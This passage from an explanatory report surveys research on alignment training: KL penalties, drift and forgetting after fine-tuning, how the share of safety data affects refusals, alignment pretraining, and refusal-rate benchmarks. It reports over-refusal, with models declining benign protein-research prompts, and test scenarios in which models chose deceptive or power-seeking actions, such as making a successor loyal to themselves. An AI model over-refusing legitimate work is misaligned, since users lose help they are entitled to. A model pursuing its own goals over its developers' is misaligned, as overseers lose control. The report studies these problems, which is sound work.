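The accuracy of an estimate matters less here than the direction in which it pushes the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, a paper first posted in October 2025, worked out how strongly each version pushes against an answer the model has just given. If π is the answer's probability under the model in training and ρ its probability under the reference, the strength is

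K1 in the reward: ln(π/ρ)

K3 in the loss: 1 − ρ/π

K1 in the loss: 1

| Answer's probability, relative to the reference | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as high | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 times as high | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| The same | 0 | 0 |
| A hundredth as high | −4.6 | −99 |

A negative number means the penalty makes the answer more likely. K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for a reverse KL. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, gives a similar gradient when the trained model is close to the reference model. But it resists only weakly when the trained model has made an answer much more likely than it was under the reference model, and very strongly when the trained model produces an answer it has made much less likely. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that using K3 in the loss amounts to a forward KL calculated token by token.

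When the K1 estimate of the KL penalty is placed in the loss, it pushes equally hard against every sampled answer, regardless of how likely the reference model was to produce it, so it adds noise but has no average effect. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, a run that used this version with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.5 had nearly indistinguishable training curves from a run with no penalty.

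Even the two stable versions of the penalty give different results at the same β. With β at 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on a standard mathematics test with K1 in the reward and 61.3% with K3 in the loss. Keeping K1 in the reward but doubling β to 0.1 gave 61.4%, so changing the version lowered the score about as much as doubling the coefficient. The relative size of the two effects seems to vary by model, though. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change of version lowered the score from 48.1% to 41.9%, while doubling β lowered it only to 46.2%.

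### What still limits change when β is zero

Huang and colleagues' original run used DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO that leaves out the KL penalty but keeps another restraint on the model, called clipping.

In this kind of training, the model writes a batch of answers, and the program then makes several small updates based on that batch. At each update, it compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch. With a typical clipping range of 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a good answer no longer improves the training objective once that probability has risen by 20%. The same is true of lowering the probability of a token from a bad answer once it has fallen by 20%. Later updates on the same batch then have little further effect through those tokens.

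Clipping limits the speed of change but not the total, because each new batch comes from the updated model and the program measures the 20% from there. A token whose probability rose by 20% with every batch would be about 6 times as likely after ten batches and 38 times as likely after twenty. A KL penalty keeps pulling the model towards the same reference model however long training lasts, unless the developers replace the reference.

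Slower change can still matter. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty (β = 0), using PPO, the older method from which GRPO and DAPO took clipping. They noted that PPO's restraint on each step also made the distance from the starting model grow much more slowly. This restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they didn't know why.

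Clipping has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, because the current and earlier probabilities are then the same. The main experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* used one update per batch, as did the tests of K1 in the loss at a β of 0.5. In those runs, setting β to zero removed the last explicit limit, leaving only indirect ones such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

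Large training runs often learn from answers written by a slightly out-of-date copy of the model, because this saves time. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, this kind of training became unstable without a KL penalty. A β of just 0.005 kept it stable, but only with one of the two versions of the penalty that work. So a coefficient that has almost no effect in one training system can be necessary for stability in another.

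### Alignment drift after fine-tuning on a task

Companies often fine-tune a model for some other job after it has had alignment training. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the model's alignment. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery, bias and willingness to accept correction.

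Experiments on two of the models compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with versions that included a KL penalty. The table covers 112 combinations of model, task and detailed test score. "Drift" is the average absolute change from the original model. A score counts as unchanged if the researchers could be statistically confident that it moved by less than 5 points.

| β | Average drift | Clearly shifted | Unchanged |
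|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

Average drift fell with every increase in β, although the smallest penalty made no real difference to how many scores shifted. The coefficient was again informative within a set of matched runs.

However, reducing drift doesn't necessarily improve alignment. Across all four models, supervised fine-tuning without a penalty had improved 28 scores, worsened 30 and left 2 unchanged. The KL penalty pulled the models back towards their original behaviour whether a score had improved or worsened, so it undid some of the improvements too.

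The penalty also wasn't just a substitute for stopping early. One model's ability to follow precise instructions had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint the researchers tested, and it ended 11.8 points down. Stopping at that first checkpoint would have avoided less than half of the drop. Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning against a reward model, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it is a reason not to extend it to other kinds of training.

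Elcock and colleagues also trained all four models with reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a β of 0.005, and average drift was only 1.53 points. The supervised runs with a β of 0.5 did not stay much closer to the original models, even though their coefficient was a hundred times higher. The averages for the two methods aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different models and different groupings of the test scores. The supervised runs also had learning rates two to four times as high, and there was only one run for each combination. But the researchers' broader comparison, which covered the same scores for both methods, supports the same conclusion. Models drifted by 4.96 points after supervised fine-tuning without a penalty, more than three times as much as after reinforcement learning.

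### Predicting forgetting from the KL distance

One explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then measured how much they had forgotten of everything else. At the same accuracy on the new task, the copies trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. None of the reinforcement learning runs used an explicit KL penalty.

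To find a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method, the researchers used a much smaller network that they could train to completion many times. They trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still classified the clothing. The forward KL from the original network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the reverse KL accounted for 93%. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%.

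In the language models, the figure for the forward KL was 0.71, which the researchers attributed to noisier measurements. The relationship is still strong, and it held across both training methods and many settings. It is also practical, because developers can measure the KL on the training task without testing everything the model might have forgotten.

Reinforcement learning has this advantage because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by method A 30% of the time, and correctly by method B 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the others, the model will use A 75% of the time and B 25%, which is a reverse KL of 0.92 nats from the original model. This is the lowest reverse KL possible for a model that always answers correctly. Supervised fine-tuning on the work of a teacher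 who always uses B would give a reverse KL of 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that an idealised form of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches this closest solution without a KL penalty. Real training may not reach it. In Geodesic's toy models, the more common of two good strategies displaced the other. But even if the model ended up using only A, the divergence would be 1.20 nats, about half of what the teacher's answers would require.

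They also tested whether forgetting depends on how far the network moves or on something else about reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, they worked out which correct labels would move the network least and used those for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

If this is right, the KL coefficient β should matter little for forgetting in reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Retaining by Doing* by training Llama and Qwen models using GRPO, with β at 0.05 and at zero. The balance between learning the new task and forgetting old ones was similar either way, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions. The old tasks included two safety tests, so the result bears on alignment as well as general ability. They also reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning by having the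 model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, a change that a KL coefficient would not reflect.

Their result may seem to clash with Huang and colleagues' complaint that the reverse KL loses modes, since reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to minimising a reverse KL. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where one bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the model could form only a single bell curve, reverse KL did slightly worse. To learn 90% of the new task, it lost 70% of its overlap with the old knowledge, against 64% for forward KL. If the model could form two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while forward KL lost 12% of the overlap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows mathematically that reverse-KL updates barely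 disturb old behaviour when the training target includes it and the model already has it right. The findings probably differ because Huang and colleagues' model was losing alternative solutions to the problems it was training on, whereas the simulation concerns knowledge that the new task hardly touches.

At least one result appears to be an exception to the link between distance and forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL distance from the original than the fine-tuned model did, but it kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that the original model relied on for chemistry questions,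 compared with 52% for the fine-tuned model. The researchers suggest that a model's outputs can change substantially while the internal mechanisms that produce them stay intact.

The researchers tested a single model and measured the KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one, so both findings could be true. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why the relationship holds, or whether it extends to the largest models. Their tests of forgetting covered common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and programming, but not refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that safety scores fell as models moved away from their safety-trained versions, which suggests that refusals often follow the same pattern. A developer who wanted to rely on the KL distance for safety would still need to check whether refusals follow it in their own model.

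## Experiments that vary the share of safety data

Developers also choose what share of the training data is meant to teach safe behaviour, and outsiders often treat that share as a sign of how seriously a developer took safety. Fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task can weaken its refusals even when the task data is harmless. Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that mixing in a small number of safety examples reduces this effect. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method has since become common practice. In later experiments that varied the share of safety data, a larger share sometimes made models safer and sometimes made them much less safe.

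### What a fraction hides

Refusals are short, so if a dataset has 1,000 refusals of 30 tokens each and 9,000 ordinary answers of 500 tokens each, the refusals are 10% of the examples but only 0.7% of the tokens. Their weight in training depends partly on how the software averages the loss. They get about 0.7% of the weight if it averages over all the tokens in a batch, and 10% if it averages within each answer first.

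The amount of safety text can also change a lot while the share of safety examples stays the same. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 ordinary ones in every run of their main comparison of safety answers. For one model, they generated the safety answers with two methods, and the answers averaged 36 words with one and 117 with the other.

A fraction also leaves out how much the model still has to learn from the examples. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the example answer. The model calculates p from the scores it assigns to all possible tokens:

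p = exp(z) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here z is the score of the token in the example, and the sum runs over every possible token. Taking logarithms gives ln p = z − ln Σ exp(zⱼ). The slope of this with respect to z, which is how hard training pushes the score up, is

1 − p

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If it already gives it 99%, the push is 0.01. A thousand refusals that the model would almost certainly have written anyway therefore push about as hard as ten that it finds very unlikely. (Common optimisers rescale the total, but that doesn't change how much each example contributes to it.)

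Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues paired four harmful prompts with different safe answers and calculated the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training would make. A stock refusal had a loss of 6.74 and a gradient of size 58.6. Natural answers that engaged with the particular request had a loss of 1.23 and a gradient of size 7.3. The formula predicts a larger gradient for the stock refusal, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A loss of 1.23 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 29%, which still leaves a lot to learn. Natural answers also vary more, so their gradients may partly cancel out.

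An example that produces a large gradient isn't necessarily a good training example. The model learned to reproduce the stock refusal almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and it learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. After that, it could learn very little from more copies of the same refusal.

### The same 1% with opposite effects

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three open models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 72 for school mathematics. They took the safety examples from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

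| Safety data added | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers from Llama, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. Someone who knew only the fraction of safety data would have expected both runs to be about equally safe, and safer than the run with no safety data. Another table in the paper gives slightly different averages for some of the Llama runs, but the order is the same.

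The researchers blame low-quality examples. One of the examples their method ranked lowest contains a question about slipping an insect into someone's food, and the answer goes along with the idea. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also used harmful prompts from BeaverTails but supplied their own answers. When they used stock refusals, the rate of unsafe responses from a Llama model with no previous safety training fell from 92.5% to 44.6%. This suggests that the problem was the answers in BeaverTails rather than the prompts, although a model with no safety training also had more room to improve.

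Even the same examples had different effects depending on the fine-tuning task. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a common-sense test, random BeaverTails examples raised its rate of unsafe answers from 16.5% to 79.2%, but when they fine-tuned it on translation, the rate stayed at about 14%.

Raising safety data's share of the tokens didn't help. The researchers picked the Aegis examples with the longest answers, which kept safety data at 1% of examples but gave it more of the tokens. Llama then answered 53.7% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 7.5% when they picked Aegis examples at random. A refusal doesn't take many words, so the longest answers may well include fewer refusals.

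Their own selection method looks for refusals that the model hasn't learned yet. For each harmful prompt, it uses the model's internal representations to estimate how much closer the example answer is to a refusal than the answer the model would have given. It then picks the examples with the largest gaps.

A simpler experiment tested the idea behind this. The researchers divided Aegis prompts into those that a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts that the model had answered unsafely made all three models safer than training on the others did. The 1 − p formula predicts this only roughly, because a model that already refuses may word its refusals differently and still learn from the example.

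In models fine-tuned on school mathematics, adding more random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small number of Aegis examples made them much safer, but adding more sometimes undid part of the gain, possibly because the models overfitted to the kinds of harm in the sample.

### When volume matters and when type does

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, sorted harmful prompts into three types: those that mention a dangerous fact or substance without any sign of malice, those that show malicious intent without mentioning anything dangerous, and those that do both. The researchers mixed different amounts of this data with about 260,000 general examples and tested how safely the trained models responded to each type.

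Safety scores on prompts that showed only malicious intent rose quickly and then levelled off, with little benefit from more than 3,000 such examples. Scores on prompts about dangerous facts kept rising as the researchers added up to 100,000 examples.

They think this is because the model lacked knowledge. Acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller, while acetomorphine is another name for heroin. A model that doesn't know this can't respond well to questions about both, however willing it is to refuse. Consistent with this, they raised one model's score on dangerous facts from 72.9% to 90.1% by letting it look up information and check its own answers, without adding safety data.

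Their final recipe used 14,000 safety examples: 10,000 about dangerous facts, 3,000 about malicious intent and 1,000 about both. They compared it with larger amounts of safety data and ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B. The researchers collected the 10,000 hard requests from a search app.

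| Safety examples | Share of data | Safe on BeaverTails | Safe on hard requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 95.4% | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| 20,000, ordinary DPO | 7% | 97.2% | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| 60,000, ordinary DPO | 19% | 99.3% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| 14,000, selected | 5% | 98.2% | 90.2% | 67.9% |

The two runs with ordinary DPO ranked in the order their shares of safety data would suggest. The run on selected data had the smallest share and did best by far on the hard requests, but training on 60,000 examples gave better results on BeaverTails. The researchers also changed the training method for the selected data to focus on the most relevant parts of each answer, so the gain on hard requests may owe as much to the method as to the mix of examples.

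### Eight examples

In some cases, a small number of examples is enough to substantially reduce harmful answers. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) took models that write out their reasoning before they answer and trained them to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". They did not train the rest of the reasoning. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they used 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems. Training took 90 seconds and reduced the model's rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts from 36.2% to 7.7%.

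Half of the examples in that run were safety examples, but they contained only 320 training tokens. If the worked solutions to the mathematics problems averaged 4,000 tokens, safety data made up about 0.2% of all training tokens.

The researchers then varied the share of harmful prompts among the 80 examples. Most of the improvement in safety came with the first 10%, or eight examples, and safety hardly changed between 10% and 100%. The share was therefore a reasonable guide to whether a run had any safety training, but not to how much difference the training made.

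Eight examples probably sufficed because the model could already recognise most harmful requests once it considered the question. Without any training, its rate of harmful answers fell to 20.7% when the researchers put the same phrase at the start of its reasoning. Eight examples are much less likely to teach a model something it doesn't know, such as the chemical names of heroin.

The exact phrase also mattered a great deal. The researchers repeated the training with the same settings but used "I think it's a harmful request" instead. Harmful answers fell even further, to 2.7%, but the model's score on a mathematics test dropped from 90.4% to 47.6%. With the original phrase, it had dropped only to 84.0%. The model trained on the new phrase sometimes stopped after a safety warning, even when the question was an ordinary mathematics problem.

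They tested the effect of the share of safety data on only one model, and the training didn't protect it against every attack. An attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get the model to comply still succeeded 26.3% of the time, down from 95.0%.

### Runs in which a larger share meant safer models

Two studies found a more orderly relationship. In one, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models on mixes in which 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the examples taught safe behaviour. As the share rose, the models became safer and their ordinary answers got worse.

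All four mixes contained the same 1,000 safety examples. The researchers raised the safety share by cutting the number of ordinary examples from 9,000 to 250, so the dataset shrank from 10,000 examples to 1,250. If each run made the same number of passes through its data, the run with the smallest safety share also involved eight times as much training as the run with the largest. The result is good evidence that ordinary data can dilute safety training, but it doesn't show the effect of adding safety examples while keeping everything else the same.

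They measured safety immediately after this training, and again after fine-tuning the models on 10,000 additional ordinary instructions. As the share of safety data rose, safety after the further training, which they call retention, improved faster than immediate safety, which stopped improving at very high shares. Testing the models only before the further training would have missed part of the benefit of a larger share.

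The wording of the safety answers also affected retention. In another experiment, the researchers kept the share of safety data at 10% and compared stock refusals with natural answers that explained what was wrong with the request. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers. The safety prompts differed between models, so the fairest comparison is between the two rows for each model.

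| Model | Safety answers | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Natural answers did better in every case. For Llama, their advantage was modest at first but grew to 19 points after the further training. The researchers suggest that stock refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they depend so little on the request. The natural answers were also longer and more varied, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

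The other study, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, October 2025), combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones, so the safety share fell from 50% to 17%. With more general data, safety improved less and the models kept more of their general abilities. The number of safety examples was again constant, so this too is evidence about dilution. The two studies used different safety data and partly different models, which makes the shared pattern more convincing.

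Mou and colleagues also compared training on a mix that was 25% safety data with training on safety data alone. Before training, a set of jailbreak prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 40.1% of the time. The mix reduced this to 16.3%, and safety data alone to 0.05%.

Training on safety data alone could badly damage a model, though. Llama3.1-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests. The researchers then repeated the training with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This time the model scored 53.5% on the knowledge test, and jailbreaks succeeded 0.45% of the time. Both runs had a safety-data fraction of 100%, but the second barely affected the model's general abilities.

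The choice of general data also mattered. Mixing in examples from the LIMA dataset gave the largest improvement in safety and the largest loss of general ability, while the OpenOrca dataset had the smallest effect on both. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so that mix may also have had a larger share of safety data.

### A curve based on 16 and 34 prompts

Raising the share of safety data may not always move behaviour in the same direction. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports six versions of a small Portuguese model, all trained with the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers. Only the amount of general data varied, from 10% to 60% of the mix, so the share of refusals fell from about 76% to 34%. The table shows four of the six runs.

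| General data | Refusals in the mix | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Over-refusal fell steadily until general data made up half of the mix, then rose again. The developers recommend a mix with about 40% general data.

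The drop from 11 wrongly refused prompts to 2 is probably real, but the later rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of wrong refusals is about 2% to 19% with 2 refusals out of 34 prompts, and about 5% to 27% with 4.

The safety results are even less certain. A model that handles 15 of 16 prompts safely could have a true safety rate from about 72% to 99%. Each mix also had only one run, so a different random seed might have moved the low point of the curve. The developers acknowledge these limits and call for tests with 150 to 300 prompts of each kind.

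The released model, which had 48.3% general data, was tested on more prompts. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts (confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (5.8% to 14.3%). Even with the larger test, the interval for over-refusal is wide enough to include most of the difference between the 50% and 60% runs.

### Safety data before alignment training

Published fractions often describe only one stage of training, and the data from other stages can matter more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. For one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. For another, the AI in the documents behaves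 badly.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model chose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered only some of the scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
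| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical post-training. The data included 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them safety examples (about 7%), and 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them about safety (about 10%). Afterwards, with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

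The gap might have been smaller with different post-training. The safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking. Each version also had only one run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in later training when the model has already learned a clear idea of it. The effect of a kind of pretraining data can therefore reverse by the end of training.

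The meaning of the fraction also depends on when the model is trained on the documents. The researchers trained the model with ordinary pretraining on another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time without the special prompt. The model trained on such documents throughout pretraining did so 13.2% of the time, although it was trained on about ten times as many of them. A developer could truthfully report the share of late documents as 50%, counting only the text in their own stage, or as 0.09%, counting all the text the model was trained on.

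### When the fraction ranks runs correctly

The share of safety data is most reliable as an indicator of alignment pressure when the runs start from the same model, use the same training method and take their safety examples from the same good source. The share also has to be low enough that the model still has something to learn. A developer comparing two versions of a recipe can often meet these conditions. Outsiders comparing companies usually can't, particularly since each company may have chosen its mix to suit its own model.

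Even a large amount of safety data may do nothing if the training method is wrong for the model. The Manacá developers trained an earlier version of their model with DPO before they turned to supervised fine-tuning. Each training pair contained a refusal and the model's own harmful answer. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 harmful prompts when it wrote freely. Mou and colleagues also got poor results when they trained Llama with DPO on a mix that was 25% safety data, as the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 18.3% to 21.2%.

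A larger fraction of safety data can mean more safety data or less of everything else, and it also helps to know which. Jeung and colleagues used eight safety examples, which made up 10% of their data, while Tan and colleagues used 14,000, which made up about 5%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added about 72 safety examples to their mathematics data, making up 1%, and whether these made the model safer depended on which dataset the examples came from.

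## Comparing released models by refusal rate

People outside a company can rarely see its training data or settings, but they can send its model prompts and count how often it declines. The refusal rate is therefore one of the few safety-related numbers that anyone can compare across developers, though it depends heavily on the prompts used.

### One model, two refusal rates

A model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones will refuse 14% of a test set in which one prompt in ten is harmful, and 50% of a test set in which half are.

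A second model refuses half of all requests, whether or not they are harmful. On the set that is half harmful, its refusal rate is 50%, the same as the first model's. On the set that is one-tenth harmful, its rate is still 50%, so it looks far stricter than the first model, although it is useless as a safeguard.

Youden's J, a measure borrowed from diagnostic medicine, separates the two:

J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

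The first model has a J of 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, and the second has a J of 0. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones would have a negative score. If h is the share of harmful prompts in the test set, then

overall refusal rate = refusal rate on harmless prompts + h · J

So J also measures how fast a model's refusal rate rises as the test set becomes more harmful, and the second model's rate doesn't rise at all.

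J depends on which prompts are used, but not on the proportion that are harmful. For example, a model may easily recognise that a request for a bomb recipe is harmful but struggle with a request that only a chemist would find alarming.

### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) used J to compare 19 models in May 2026. Its 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins are split into 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group set the same task and differ mainly in the protein involved. The benign version uses a human protein with no biosecurity flags, and the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms, so the work could serve either medicine or weapons.

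Twelve of the models were American, six were Asian and one was European. Each answered every prompt five times, with the same short system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's request). A panel of other language models classified the answers, and no judge graded a model from its own company. The refusal rates include outright refusals and deflections. The table shows six of the 19 models, with J calculated from the dual-use and benign prompts.

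| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | Rank by refusals | J | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 1 | 0.038 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 2 | 0.234 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 3 (tied) | 0.667 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 6 | 0.298 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 7 | 0.787 | 1 |
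| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 10 | 0.132 | 8 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but refused the benign prompts almost as often as the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as many prompts overall and distinguished between the two kinds better than any other model.

A rise in the overall refusal rate can be mistaken for stronger safety training. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so none of the increase came from those prompts. Refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, and J fell by 65%.

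The refusal rate was more informative at the bottom of the ranking. Eleven models refused fewer than 10% of the prompts, and none had a J above 0.14. This is partly because J can't be higher than the refusal rate on harmful prompts.

### How far to trust the rankings

J weights the two kinds of mistake equally. Opus 4.6 answered none of the dual-use prompts and refused a third of the benign ones, while Grok 4.20 answered 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and refused 3.0% of the benign ones. If answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing a benign one, Opus 4.6 performs better on this test. Many people would put that ratio much higher for biological weapons.

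They might also disagree that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. One prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that independent experts would have to decide when a refusal was warranted, and that their study didn't include this step.

The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts with no stated medical or defensive purpose. When they calculated J from these and the benign prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922, the second highest. GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the openly harmful ones. Grok 4.20 ranked first in both calculations, and Kimi K2.6 stayed near the bottom.

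Some of the refusals may have had little to do with training. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's models was a content-filter message from the company's service. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their figures as describing the deployed service, including its filters, rather than the model's weights alone. The jump in refusals between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could reflect a stricter filter, a change in training or both.

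The system prompt can also change the refusal rate without any training. The researchers tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of the test prompts and five of the models. Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the test prompts under three of the alternatives. Under the fourth, an instruction to decline anything that might plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents and to refuse when in doubt, it refused 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% throughout.

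RefusalBench covers only protein research, so it can't show how these models handle fraud, self-harm or hate speech. It also doesn't include jailbreaks. Even within protein research, refusal rates varied greatly by task. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict its structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

A refusal rate also counts every answer as either a refusal or not. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial, hedged answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and eight other models gave similar answers less often. These answers could be harmless background or a working method with a warning attached. The researchers haven't yet analysed their content, so it is unclear whether Gemini's low refusal rate on these prompts is a problem.

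### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (May 2026) measured the two kinds of mistake separately. They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four public benchmarks. Two language models classified each of about 7 million responses as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Besides over-refusal, they measured harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that a model answered unsafely.

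The table shows five models on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |

Qwen and DeepSeek hardly ever refused a harmless prompt, but DeepSeek gave harmful answers almost 200 times as often as Qwen. Airavata refused far more than the others and still answered more than a tenth of the toxic prompts unsafely. Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusal rate and harmful-answer rate was close to zero (−0.032).

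The researchers conclude that a model's refusal rate reveals almost nothing about its vulnerability to harmful prompts, but their result covers only refusals of harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts are necessarily informative, because a model that refuses such a prompt hasn't answered it unsafely. The sample is also only 21 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

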